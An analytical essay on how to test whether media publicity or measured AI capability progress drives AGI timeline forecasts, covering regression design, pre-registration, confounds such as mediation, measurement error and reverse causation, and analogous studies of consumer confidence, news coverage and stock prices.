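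These calculations assume that each month adds fresh information. Granger and Newbold quote a formula by the statistician Maurice Kendall for two unrelated series in which a fraction φ of each month's value carries over to the next:

*variance of the correlation = (1/n) × (1 + φ²) / (1 − φ²)*

If φ is 0.7, 80 months contain about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the smallest detectable correlation rises to about 0.52.

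A few large episodes add to the problem. Suppose publicity changes by one unit in each of 76 ordinary months and by six units in each of four extraordinary ones, such as the month after ChatGPT's launch. A regression weighs observations by the square of their distance from the average, so those four months supply about 65% of the information about *b*. If forecasts moved for some other reason in two of them, the data from the other 76 months would not be enough to correct the estimate. A researcher should at least repeat the regression leaving out each large episode in turn.

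Following more forecasters doesn't add much information either, because their forecasts move together. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, Benjamin Todd is the only forecaster whose date moved earlier across 2025. Following ten people through the same three swings gives ten times as many rows as following one, but still only three swings. The standard errors have to allow for correlation between different forecasters' revisions in the same month.

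Testing whether *b* exceeds *c* is much harder than testing either against zero. When the predictors are standardised and have a correlation of ρ,

*variance of (b − c) = 2 × (1 + ρ) × variance of b*

In the invented example, ρ is 0.47, so the difference has about three times the variance of *b*. The difference is also only about a third the size of *b*, because a typical change in publicity moves the forecast by 0.34 standard deviations and a typical surprise moves it by 0.23. Detecting an effect a third as large takes nine times as much data. Together, the higher variance and smaller effect multiply the data required by about 26, to roughly 1,750 months, or nearly 150 years. The regression therefore cannot realistically show whether hype or progress matters more, which is the question people most want answered, unless one effect is far larger than the other.

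### Registering the analysis in advance

The choices so far leave enormous freedom. A researcher could use either Metaculus question, the median date or a fixed-date probability, and monthly or quarterly data. Publicity could be searches, distinct stories, signed coverage or posts on forecasters' forums. Capability could be the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's 50% or 80% time horizon. There could be anything from zero to four lags, and the months around ChatGPT's launch could be in or out. That makes

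*2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 960*

analyses, all defensible. If publicity had no effect whatsoever, about 48 of them would still be significant at the 5% level on average. The analyses overlap, so the false positives would tend to come in clusters, and a researcher who found one could "confirm" it with several close relatives. Even 20 independent analyses give a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

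A researcher can prevent this by publishing the whole specification before seeing the data. A compact version might be:

| Choice | Registered specification |
|---|---|
| Forecast change | Metaculus question 5121: monthly change in the log odds of AGI by the end of 2035, minus the drift expected without news |
| Publicity | Change in signed coverage in twelve named outlets, reprints included; search terms "AI" and "artificial intelligence"; raters don't see the forecasts |
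| Secondary publicity measure | Google Trends topic for artificial general intelligence, worldwide, average of seven downloads |
| Capability surprise | Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as published that month, minus the trend of the previous twelve months |
| Lags | Current month and the four before it; *b* and *c* are sums |
| Standard errors | Newey–West with *L* = 1.3√*n* and the stricter cut-offs |
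| Reversal window | Six months |
| Large episodes | Repeat without each of the three months with the largest changes in coverage |

The decision rule needs the same precision. Publicity counts as a predictor if the 95% confidence interval for *b* lies wholly above zero. It counts as the stronger predictor only if the interval for *b* − *c* does too. To conclude that there is overreaction, the researcher needs a positive *b* and an interval for λ wholly below zero. To conclude that publicity has no important effect, the interval for *b* must lie inside a narrow band around zero, whose width is also registered. Any other result is inconclusive, and the power calculation suggests that this will be the most common outcome.

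Even if the specification is registered in December 2026, a clean test has to use data from January 2027 onward. Anyone who designs the test has already seen the ChatGPT boom and the slump of 2025, and may unintentionally choose a specification that suits them. The data from 2020 to 2026 are still useful for exploration. The clean test would have 24 months of data by the end of 2028, enough to detect only a very strong effect. It would reach 80 months in August 2033, nearly three years after the median date that Metaculus forecasters gave for AGI in mid-2026.

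## Why publicity can predict forecasts without any hype

The regression could find a clearly positive *b* even if forecasters give each headline exactly the weight it deserves, because press coverage of AI reflects real advances, investment and the forecasts themselves as well as hype. AGI dates would then move earlier when coverage rises, even across months with similar capability surprises, and many people would wrongly conclude that hype drives the forecasts.

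### Forecasters learn about progress from the press

Few forecasters measure AI systems themselves. Most hear of an advance by reading about it, which makes coverage a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts:

*advance → coverage → forecast*

Suppose a capability surprise of one unit moves forecasts by one month directly, through people who try the new model. It also produces two extra units of coverage, and each of those moves forecasts by 1.5 months. The total effect of the surprise is

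*1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4 months*

The joint regression compares months with the same coverage, so its *c* is 1, and it attributes the other three months of the effect to publicity. If every forecaster relied on newspapers, *c* would be zero, even though advances in AI had caused every revision.

Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, call this mistake "overcontrol bias". Leaving coverage out and regressing forecast changes on capability surprises alone avoids it, and gives the full four months as long as the other causes of coverage are unrelated to the surprises. Controlling for Google searches instead of coverage wouldn't help, because people search for what they have read about, and controlling for a consequence of the mediator partly controls for the mediator.

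Because advances in AI capability cause both media coverage and forecast revisions, a regression estimating the effect of publicity has to control for capability. Estimating the full effect of capability requires a separate regression that leaves publicity out.

Even the estimate for publicity is biased if the press and the forecasters both respond to something that the capability measure misses. Suppose AI news consists of benchmark results and robot demonstrations, which are unrelated and equally important. Forecasters ignore the press, read the technical reports on both, and move their dates one month for each unit of either. Coverage is the sum of both, plus a little random variation. A joint regression then gives a coefficient of almost one for coverage (*b*) and almost zero for benchmarks (*c*), although the true values are zero and one. This happens because, among months with equal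 coverage, those with weaker benchmark results must have had more impressive robot demonstrations, which moved forecasts just as far.

Cinelli and colleagues show that this can happen whenever an unmeasured variable affects both the mediator and the outcome. In the example, regressing on benchmarks alone still gives the correct effect of one month, but it doesn't estimate the effect of publicity. To estimate that, the researcher also needs a measure of progress in robotics.

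### The better-measured variable gets the larger coefficient

Publicity can also beat capability simply because researchers measure it more accurately. Let *N* be the real news about AI in a month, with a variance of 1, and suppose that the forecast change *F* equals *N* exactly, so there is no hype. A publicity measure *P* equals *N* plus noise with a variance of 0.25. A benchmark *B* equals *N* plus noise with a variance of 1, and the two noises are independent. In a joint regression,

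*b = [cov(P,F) × var(B) − cov(B,F) × cov(P,B)] / [var(P) × var(B) − cov(P,B)²]*

where cov is the covariance and var the variance. Any two of the three series have only *N* in common, so every covariance is 1. The variances are 1.25 for publicity and 2 for the benchmark, which gives

*b = (1 × 2 − 1 × 1) / (1.25 × 2 − 1) ≈ 0.67*

*c = (1 × 1.25 − 1 × 1) / (1.25 × 2 − 1) ≈ 0.17*

Publicity's coefficient is four times the benchmark's because publicity has a quarter of the noise. Swapping the noise levels would swap the coefficients, with no change in how anyone forecasts. R² is misleading in the same way. Adding publicity to a regression on the benchmark raises R² from 50% to 83%, while adding the benchmark to a regression on publicity raises it only from 80% to 83%.

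A capability measure could realistically be this noisy. METR's error bars correspond to a standard error of roughly half a doubling. If true surprises also have a standard deviation of half a doubling, half of the variance in measured surprises is noise, as in the example. A publicity measure based on thousands of articles could easily be more precise.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use ice cream sales to illustrate the problem. On hot days people buy more ice cream and more people drown in swimming pools, so the two are correlated, although neither causes the other. In a simulation of 120 summer days, the correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. But controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4 (meaning 40% of their variance wasn't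 noise), only reduced it to 0.33. Over 10,000 repetitions, ice cream falsely appeared to have its own effect on drownings 92% of the time.

More data makes this worse because a noisy control accounts for only part of the real cause, and the rest is easier to detect in a larger sample. When reliability is 0.4, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate false-positive rates from 12% for 30 observations with strong correlations to 76% for 30,000 with weak ones. Waiting until 2033 for 80 months of clean data would therefore increase the test's power but not remove this bias.

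They also examine two common ways of reading a joint regression. The first is to call one predictor better because its coefficient is significant and the other's isn't. If the two are equally good, that conclusion can be wrong in 50% to 65% of studies at the worst sample sizes. The second is to infer two separate influences because both coefficients are significant. Two noisy measures of a single influence can also produce this result, and they do so more than 65% of the time with 300 observations, reliabilities of 0.8 and a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. So a regression could suggest that forecasters respond to both hype and progress when they respond only to progress.

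The simplest remedy is to measure capability several times. Averaging four benchmarks with independent noise would reduce the noise to the publicity measure's level, and both coefficients would be 0.44. With twenty benchmarks, *b* would fall to 0.16 and *c* would rise to 0.8. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland praises the Epoch Capabilities Index for pooling a lot of data. But pooling can't remove errors that the benchmarks share. If they all consist of tidy, easily checked problems, they will all miss the same failures on messy work.

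A latent-variable model goes further by estimating the noise and subtracting it. Take two benchmarks like *B*. Their covariance with each other is 1, which must be the variance of the news they share, so the remaining 1 in each benchmark's variance is noise. Replacing var(*B*) = 2 with the noise-free value of 1 in the formulas gives

*b = (1 × 1 − 1 × 1) / (1.25 × 1 − 1) = 0*

*c = (1 × 1.25 − 1 × 1) / (1.25 × 1 − 1) = 1*

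which is the truth. If only one measure exists, Westfall and Yarkoni suggest assuming a range of reliabilities and reporting where the conclusion changes. A finding that publicity matters only if METR's surprises are at least 90% reliable would convince nobody.

Correcting for measurement error in the control requires far more data. In their simulations, detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 with 80% power took about 80 observations when the control was perfectly reliable, 180 when its reliability was 0.8, and 1,200 when it was 0.4. Collecting 1,200 monthly observations would take 100 years. These figures assume that the control overlaps heavily with the predictor, as benchmarks and press coverage probably do.

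### Forecasts make news

Forecasts can also attract media coverage. *AI 2027* was published on 3 April 2025. Within a few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, almost a million people had visited its website and 166,000 had watched a single interview about it. Its authors had appeared on shows including the *New York Times* technology podcast *Hard Fork* and conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* analyses nine examples from Chinese news outlets, forums, video sites and blogs. Lifland told AXRP that the attention was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

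Lifland's forecasts show how this could mislead a regression. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his median date for AGI as 2032 in December 2024 and 2031 in April 2025. He attributes the change to the results of the models built for the AI 2027 scenario. In monthly data, the 2031 forecast and the heavy coverage of the scenario both appear in April 2025, so the coverage seems to explain a revision that he made while preparing the scenario.

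Later revisions also made news. After the same group published a new model with later dates, the *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The *Independent*, the *Daily Mirror* and others followed. The AI Futures Project complained that several of these outlets had compared the scenario's most likely year with a central estimate from the new model, a difference that does not measure how much anyone's forecast changed.

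The direction of the bias depends on the publicity measure. In signed coverage, stories about a delay count as negative and coincide with a forecast moving later, so *b* is too high. The same stories raise a simple count of articles as the forecast moves later, so *b* is too low with that measure.

Using only coverage from before each revision isn't enough to rule out reverse causation in a crowd forecast, because that coverage may be a reaction to earlier revisions. If the Metaculus median takes four months to absorb some news and journalists write about the movement after the first month, their articles will predict the other three months of it even if they have no influence on it. Including the forecast's own past changes in the regression reduces this problem. A researcher should also drop articles that are mainly about a forecast, and exclude people who wrote a widely covered forecast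 from the sample around its publication.

Some of these articles still influence other forecasters, who may count the same evidence twice. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) began by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. A reader who sees those three predictions, then the scenario, then a newspaper article about the scenario may think each one adds evidence. The scenario added its own modelling, but the article adds almost nothing. Excluding coverage of forecasts therefore removes some genuine hype along with the reverse causation, so it is worth running the regression both with and without that coverage.

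### Publicity changes who forecasts, and when

Publicity also attracts new forecasters. If those who join during booms expect AGI sooner than the regulars do, the average forecast moves earlier even if nobody changes their mind, which biases the test towards finding hype. This can happen in surveys of a profession as well as on forecasting websites. Lifland told AXRP that a lot of people are now getting into AI safety because of *AI 2027*. A future survey of AI safety researchers would include them, and people who choose a career after reading a scenario about imminent AGI probably expect it sooner than average.

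Following the same people over time removes the effect of newcomers, but publicity also prompts past forecasters to return. A Metaculus user might have entered a date thirty months ago and forgotten about it. Suppose steady AI progress has since moved the date she privately expects one month earlier each month. If a front-page story reminds her of the question, she will move her published date thirty months earlier. In the data, she would appear to have ignored thirty months of progress and then overreacted to a headline, even though the headline affected only when she updated.

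The remedy is to compare each revision with all the capability surprises since that person's previous prediction, not just the latest month's. Surveys on fixed dates avoid the problem because everyone answers whether or not AI is in the news. Controlling for the number of forecasters is risky. A striking new model may both bring people to the site and change their minds, so holding participation fixed could introduce the same bias as in the robot example.

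### Investment is evidence about future progress

News of investment can justify an earlier AGI date before any AI system improves. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much. They assume that AI ability depends on computing power and algorithms, and that companies find better algorithms by running experiments, which also takes computing power. Since computing power and METR's time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, it follows that

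*future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)*

If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. OpenAI's spending projections implied slower compute growth from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that completes month-long tasks 50% of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

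In the earlier example, the forecaster puts AGI 7.4 doublings of the time horizon away, or 52 months at seven months per doubling. If growth in compute halves after two years, the first 3.4 doublings still take 24 months, but the other four take 14 months each, for a total of about 79 months. A forecaster who expected this slowdown and then learns that companies have secured the money to avoid it should move the date more than two years earlier. The business press will cover this news widely, so in a regression on coverage and benchmarks, the whole revision would appear to be an effect of publicity.

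The size of this effect is open to dispute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power, not research labour, limits progress, which rules out an acceleration driven by AI doing the research. They checked their model on two families of language models and don't regard the result as decisive. If AIs doing research can speed up progress on existing chips, money matters less. But the principle doesn't depend on the exact figures, and Lifland told AXRP that he would predict AGI significantly earlier if he didn't expect growth in compute to slow.

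The separate investment variable should therefore measure surprises, as the capability variable does. In this model, a record-breaking deal gives forecasters no reason to change their forecasts if it only keeps compute on its expected path.

The hardest case is hype that attracts investment. Suppose an empty publicity campaign persuades investors to fund a data centre they would otherwise have refused. A forecaster can recognise that the campaign is empty and still predict AGI sooner, because the data centre is real. In a response to *AI 2027* that the AI Futures Project discusses, Anton Leicht argues that AI companies need visible commercial success to keep investors paying for ever larger projects. The AI Futures Project thinks private demonstrations would be enough, at least for a year. If Leicht is right, investors' mood is evidence about when AGI will arrive.

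### Insiders know things, and sell things

People inside AI companies know about some advances before the public does. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck estimates that working at an AI company is as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future, counting everything relevant to AI safety. Insiders' advantage in knowing what models can do has shrunk, because competition now forces companies to release them sooner.

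An optimistic statement by a company's head may therefore carry information, but the company also has products to sell and money to raise. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* compares three versions of one prediction. In an essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Anthropic's submission to the US government said it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Readers who saw only the company's blog post about the submission got the most confident version, which said "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 and attributed this to the essay.

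A rational forecaster should respond to such statements, but only in part:

*weight = variance of information / (variance of information + variance of marketing)*

If the variance of marketing in statements is three times that of information, a forecaster should give a statement a quarter of its face value. Someone who does this moves their forecast by one month for every four that the statement implies, which produces a positive *b* without any hype. If they move it by two months instead, half of that movement is due to hype.

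Nobody knows the true ratio, but it isn't zero. In November 2025, the Redwood Research post gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance, mainly because METR's trend pointed to a 50% time horizon of only 16 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by May. Anthropic's staff had also worked through a year of the twofold speed-up that METR later reported, while outsiders were extrapolating from public results. This doesn't prove that the original prediction drew on private knowledge, since a prediction made for marketing can also be right. But someone who dismissed all company optimism as marketing would have been more surprised by what happened in 2026.

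Researchers can test for private information by checking whether insiders' statements predict later capability surprises. If executives repeatedly sound unusually confident in January and models then beat public expectations in the spring, the statements contain information and part of *b* is warranted. If their confidence predicts only fundraising, the statements are marketing. Disclosure by the companies would also help. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had promised to publish more detail on how AI has sped up its own work. Such details belong with the capability measures from the day they become public.

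### A large capability coefficient can hide bad reasoning

The confounds so far mostly make careful forecasters look hype-driven. The opposite mistake is to treat a large *c* as proof of careful forecasting. Like *b*, it has two parts:

*c = c(warranted) + c(excess)*

In the earlier example, a one-off jump of one doubling in the time horizon justified a revision of seven months, and a faster trend justified a revision of 22 months. A forecaster who treats every jump as the start of a faster trend therefore has a *c* about three times too large. If forecasters were ranked by their estimated *c* in a regression, this one would appear to be the most evidence-based person in the sample.

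Benchmark results can cause the same excitement as headlines. 80,000 Hours reports that in late 2024 OpenAI passed ARC-AGI-1, a hard reasoning test, by spending $4,500 on computing for each question. Anyone who looked only at the score would have overestimated what ordinary users could soon do with the model. But the same performance cost $11 a question a year later, so it would also have been wrong to dismiss the result as too expensive. To decide how far a score should move an AGI forecast, a forecaster has to judge cost, reliability and how well the skill transfers to real work, and we can't tell from *c* whether they did.

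Companies also choose which scores to publicise. Suppose a new model is no better than its predecessor, and a company tests it on 20 benchmarks where random error has a standard deviation of one point. If the company publishes the best five results, they will show an average gain of about 1.2 points. A capability measure built from announcements therefore partly measures publicity, and a forecaster who trusts the announcements will have a large *c*. Researchers can address this by fixing the list of benchmarks before the release, using scores from independent testers, and treating unpublished scores as missing.

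A small *c* can be just as misleading when a forecaster uses a lot of data, because a forecast can start from benchmark data and barely respond to it. One of the two models behind the dates in *AI 2027* extrapolated METR's time horizons, assuming that each doubling would come faster than the last. According to the AI Futures Project, a critic named Peter Johnson pointed out that this assumption was so strong that the model would reach AGI within a few years even from a very low starting capability. The forecasters conceded that they had implemented that part in a "quick-and-dirty way", though they had relied more on their other model.

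### What each result is compatible with

| Result | Reading that people will reach for | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| *b* positive, *c* near zero | Hype drives forecasts | Forecasters learn of real advances from the press; the capability measure is noisier than the publicity measure; it omits an important kind of progress; forecasts cause the coverage |
| *b* near zero, *c* positive | Forecasters follow the evidence | They overreact to benchmarks; companies select the scores; the publicity measure is noisy, or mixes optimistic with pessimistic coverage |
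| Both positive | Hype and progress each play a part | Forecasters respond only to progress, and both series measure it imperfectly |
| Both near zero | Forecasters ignore the world | AI did what they expected; both measures are too noisy; the record is too short |
| *b* negative | Forecasters distrust publicity | Forecasts that move later attract coverage, and the measure counts articles without regard to direction |
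| *b* positive until investment enters the equation | Forecasters fall for big deals | They expect more computing power to bring faster progress |
| *b* positive on an open site, near zero in a fixed panel | Panel members are more rational | Publicity brings newcomers to the site and reminds old users to update |
| Publicity predicts later capability surprises | The press can see ahead | Insiders' statements carry private information; hype attracts money that speeds up progress |

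## What the same tests have found in other fields

Consumer confidence, inflation expectations and public worry about climate change pose the same problem as AGI forecasts. People learn about these subjects mainly from the news, and coverage tends to rise and fall with real conditions. Economists and political scientists have spent decades trying to separate the effects of the two, usually with better data than AGI forecasts provide.

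### Recession headlines and consumer confidence

Doms and Morin (2004), in *Consumer Sentiment, the Economy, and the News Media*, ran almost the same regression on American consumer confidence. They counted articles in 30 newspapers with "recession" or "economic slowdown" in the headline or first paragraph, and made similar counts for layoffs and economic recovery. They then predicted each count from official statistics and professional forecasts, and kept the remainder:

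*unexplained coverage = actual coverage − coverage predicted from the economy*

The largest remainder came in the early 1990s, when newspapers wrote more about a mild recession than they had about the much deeper one a decade earlier.

Doms and Morin measured consumer confidence with the University of Michigan's monthly survey of about 500 households. Economic data alone explained 76% of the variation in the survey's main index. Adding professional forecasts and newspaper coverage raised that to 87%, but the two were added together, so the whole increase can't be attributed to newspaper coverage. They estimated that coverage lowered the index by about 10 points in late 1991 and early 1992.

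Some of the unexplained coverage probably reflected real hardship. The number of recession articles rose higher in the western United States in 1992 than elsewhere because of newspapers in Southern California, where the downturn was especially bad. National statistics only partly reflect a regional downturn, just as a mathematics benchmark doesn't measure progress in robotics.

The effect also faded quickly. When Doms and Morin allowed confidence and coverage to influence each other over time, the estimated effect of a burst of recession articles roughly halved and was statistically distinguishable from zero for only about a month. Only repeated bursts could keep confidence low. If publicity affected AGI forecasts in the same way, a reversal test would show forecasters undoing most of the revision within a few months.

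### When more coverage has the opposite effect

Coverage also changed how often people reconsidered their views. In months with little economic news, people updated their expectations about employment every 5.4 months on average. In months with heavy coverage, they did so every 1.9 months. The previous view of someone who hasn't updated stays in the average, so

*change in average view = share updating × (view after updating − previous average)*

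More coverage raises the share of people who update their views, but whether confidence rises or falls depends on the level they move to. In October 2002, the confidence index stood at 80.6. According to Doms and Morin's model, people who updated in November would move to 102.5, partly because share prices had risen. More articles about recession that month would therefore have raised confidence, by prompting more people to notice that conditions had improved.

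AGI forecasts could show the same pattern. Suppose the average date on a forecasting site is 2040, but after a year of disappointing models, any forecaster who reconsidered would say 2043. If 20% of forecasters update in a quiet month, the average rises by seven months. If excited coverage of a product launch raises that share to 50%, the average rises by eighteen months. In a regression, optimistic publicity would appear to lead to later forecast dates, even though what the coverage said influenced nobody. Only individual predictions would show that the coverage had just prompted more people to update.

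Doms and Morin also found that confidence in June followed May's unemployment rate rather than June's, which the government doesn't publish until July. People seemed to be responding to published figures more than to what they saw around them. Newspapers also affected people's views of the national economy more than their views of their own finances. Most people have even less direct experience of progress towards AGI than of the national economy, so coverage may matter more for AGI forecasts. Forecasters who use the latest models every day are an exception.

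Wang (2025), a student at Duke University, found that cable news still influenced how people saw the economy during the recovery from the pandemic. The effect differed between formats and audiences, which is another reason to measure the media that AGI forecasters follow.

### How fast households learn from experts

Carroll (2003), in *Macroeconomic Expectations of Households and Professional Forecasters*, asked how professional inflation forecasts reach the public. His model assumes that in each quarter a share λ of households learns the professional forecast, probably from the news, while the rest keep their old view:

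*household forecast = λ × professional forecast + (1 − λ) × last quarter's household forecast*

Carroll (2003) estimated that about 27% of households update their inflation forecasts each quarter (λ ≈ 0.27), so the typical household updates roughly once a year. Professional forecasts helped to predict household forecasts, but not the other way round. He also found some evidence that households updated faster when newspapers wrote more about inflation.

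If professionals change their forecast once and then hold it, Carroll's households will have made 27% of the change after one quarter and 72% after a year. Last winter's coverage would then predict this summer's revisions even if nobody overreacted. If AGI forecasters learned that slowly, a regression of their forecasts on coverage in the current month and the four before it would capture only about two fifths of the response.

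Expectations may well update faster than Carroll's estimate of about a year. Doms and Morin estimated a couple of months for employment expectations, and couldn't explain the difference. The average also doesn't reveal whether 27% of households adopt the whole professional forecast or every household moves 27% of the way towards it. The LEAP panel could settle this for AGI because it surveys experts and the public together, but only after it has asked for an AGI date a second time.

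### Public concern about inflation and climate change

Political scientists have studied how news coverage affects which problems people worry about. *Television News, Real-World Cues, and Changes in the Public Agenda* (Behr and Iyengar, 1985) compared American television coverage of energy, inflation and unemployment from 1974 to 1980 with real conditions and public concern. Coverage partly followed real conditions, so studies that left those conditions out had overstated television's effect on public concern.

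Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder then tested the effect experimentally for their book *News That Matters*. According to the Hoover Institution, they altered the order and emphasis of stories in television broadcasts without drawing viewers' attention to the changes. Issues that received more coverage became more important to viewers. Since the researchers chose the coverage, real events could not explain the difference. But people can come to think AGI is more important without expecting it any sooner.

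Concern about climate change has swung widely while the science has been stable. According to Gallup figures reported by The Journalist's Resource, the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% by 2010. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of concern from 2002 to 2010. The surveys had 84,086 respondents, according to Live Science's *Popular Opinion on Climate Change Traced to Political Elites*. Extreme weather had no effect on the index, and scientific information had very little. Media coverage did affect it, but coverage largely followed the state of the economy and what political leaders were saying and doing, so it was in large part a mediator. For AGI, statements by company heads and famous researchers could have a similar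 role to that of politicians here, so they should be measured as a separate variable.

A footnote in the paper reports that when Brulle and colleagues added the previous quarter's level of concern to their regressions, every other predictor became statistically insignificant, which makes the result look much less secure. They left the term out, citing work that shows it can hide real effects when the predictors follow trends. That argument is reasonable, but whether any of the other predictors was significant still depended on this one modelling choice. All those respondents supplied only 36 quarterly observations, and the Metaculus record is shorter still, so the registered specification should also state how past forecasts will be treated.

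### A cure for cancer, reported twice

One way to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of information is to find a case where publicity rose and the information stayed the same. On Sunday 3 May 1998, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about a possible cancer treatment. The drugs, which belonged to a small company called EntreMed, had shrunk tumours in mice. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*, the company's shares rose from $12 on Friday to $85 at one point on Monday, and closed at $51.81. The company's finance chief said the article had made more people aware of the research but that there were no new findings.

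Huberman and Regev (2001), in *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer*, pointed out that *Nature* and several newspapers, including the *New York Times* itself, had reported the result more than five months before the front-page story. The shares rose 28%, to $15.25, when the *Nature* paper appeared, but by May they were back to about where they had started. The price then more than quadrupled in a day when the same finding made the front page. The effect of publicity can be identified here because investors could already have known the result and the date of the front-page story is exact.

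The article did contain something new, a quote from James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, predicting that the scientist behind the drugs would cure cancer within two years. Praise from a Nobel laureate is weak evidence about a drug, but still evidence, and the front-page placement also suggested that informed people took the result seriously. Old AI results often return to the news in the same way, when a famous person comments on them.

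It is also unclear whether the rise lasted. Huberman and Regev called it permanent because the price closed above $30 throughout the next three weeks. But by March 1999, the Los Angeles Times' *Biotech Stocks Ride Roller Coaster of Publicity* reported that much of the gain had disappeared after more sceptical coverage. A researcher who stopped after three weeks would therefore conclude that investors had learned something, when ten months of prices might have pointed to an overreaction.

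EntreMed isn't a typical case either. Economists noticed it because its stock price jumped so far, and they rarely write papers about old results that reached the front page without moving prices. The case shows that publicity can move prices, and perhaps beliefs, but not how often this happens.

### Measuring stale news

Tetlock (2011), in *All the News That's Fit to Reprint*, turned the idea into a test on thousands of companies. He measured how stale each news story was by comparing its words with those of the ten previous stories about the same company. For any two stories,

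*similarity = number of different words in both / number of different words in either*

If two stories use 100 different words between them and share 60, their similarity is 0.6. Share prices reacted less to stale stories than to fresh ones, so investors partly recognised old news. But the reaction to stale stories tended to reverse over the following week, and the reversal was larger in companies whose shares individual investors traded heavily. Without the reversal, the first reaction would not prove that investors had made a mistake, since a mostly stale story might contain one new fact.

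Investors can also underreact to news. Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026) found in *The Inefficient Pricing of News* that much of the news about a company can be predicted from facts already known about it. The unpredictable part helped to predict share returns for up to 18 months, partly because investors had underreacted to negative and quantitative topics. If AGI forecasters behave similarly, they might overreact to repeated headlines and underreact to benchmark scores.

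Their method could also improve the publicity measure. When an AI company announces a launch event weeks ahead, everyone can expect heavy coverage that day, so it makes sense to subtract expected coverage from actual coverage, as the regression already subtracts expected progress from measured progress.

Researchers could use Tetlock's measure to divide AI coverage into fresh and stale, and give each its own coefficient:

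*forecast change = a + b(fresh) × fresh coverage + b(stale) × stale coverage + c × capability surprise + error*

For a forecaster who read the first reports, *b(stale)* should be close to zero. But important results get more reprints, so stale coverage partly measures how important the original news was. Counting only repeats that appear at least a month later would reduce this problem. The word count can also miss stale coverage, because a magazine can describe a year-old result in completely new words.

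### The same event with different coverage

Another approach is to compare people who saw different coverage of the same event. In *The Causal Impact of Media in Financial Markets*, Engelberg and Parsons (2009) used postcodes to assign American investors to 19 regions, each with a large city and its local newspaper. They then looked at earnings announcements by S&P 500 companies. Investors in Houston and Boston could learn the same earnings figure at the same time, even if only one city's newspaper covered it. Coverage in the local paper strongly predicted trading by local investors.

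In simplified form, their equation is

*trading = event effect + region effect + b × local coverage + error*

The event effect is the same everywhere, so it controls for whatever the announcement revealed, including anything the researchers couldn't measure. The region effect controls for lasting differences between cities. With both included, the study tests whether people traded more than usual where the newspaper covered the story. Editors might still choose stories that local readers already cared about, but in the published version of the study, the link between coverage and trading disappeared when extreme weather was likely to have disrupted newspaper deliveries. That is hard to explain unless people were responding to the newspaper.

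This design is attractive for AGI forecasts because it doesn't require measuring AI capability. A new model might get heavy coverage in Japan and very little in Brazil, but its abilities are the same in both countries, so they cancel out of the comparison. Each country would need a panel of forecasters who rely mostly on national media, and including anyone who reads English-language AI forums would spoil the comparison.

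Peress (2014), in *The Media and the Diffusion of Information in Financial Markets*, studied stock markets during national newspaper strikes in several countries. These strikes rarely have anything to do with the prospects of particular shares, so they show what happens when coverage drops for unrelated reasons. On strike days, trading fell by 12%, share prices varied 7% less within the day, and returns differed 7% less between companies, but the overall market return was no higher or lower than usual. Publicity about AI could similarly cause many forecasters to revise in both directions without changing the median, so researchers should track the number of revisions and the spread of forecasts as well as the median.

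Neither design can separate hype from learning. Investors who traded after reading the local paper may have learned about the earnings from it, and Peress concluded that newspapers make markets more efficient by spreading information. *Do Analysts Learn from the News Media?* (2024), a preliminary draft, reports that analysts who covered local companies made fewer, later and less accurate forecasts after local newspapers closed. If even professional analysts learn about companies from local newspapers, part of the effect of media coverage on AGI forecasts is probably warranted too.

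The effect of tone is easier to isolate. *Journalists and the Stock Market* (Dougal, Engelberg and colleagues, 2011) examined columnists who took turns writing about the market for the *Wall Street Journal*, some of whom were habitually more optimistic than others. Adding the columnist's identity to a regression of daily Dow Jones returns increased the share of variation it explained by about 35%. This was a relative increase in a small share, because daily returns are very hard to predict. The rota was unrelated to the day's news, so the result is better evidence of an effect of tone than a correlation between gloomy articles and falling prices.

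### Finding events for AGI forecasts

Two kinds of event would be useful. One is an AI result that suddenly becomes famous after specialists have known about it for months, as parts of the technology behind ChatGPT did. The other is an advance that specialists notice well before newspapers do.

For the first kind, the forecasters' earlier knowledge matters most, because only those who already knew the result have no reason to revise when it reaches the front page. Before the next such episode, a panel could record which results its members already know, and afterwards compare those who knew with those who didn't. The researcher also has to check that the story brought no new demonstration, price cut or endorsement.

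An advance of the second kind appears in a technical report some time before the press covers it. Forecasters who follow the evidence should make most of their revision during that time. If they revise only after newspapers cover the result, the press is either informing them or exciting them, and asking when they first heard of the result would help to tell which. GPT-6 Astra's long time horizon without written reasoning is a good candidate for this test.

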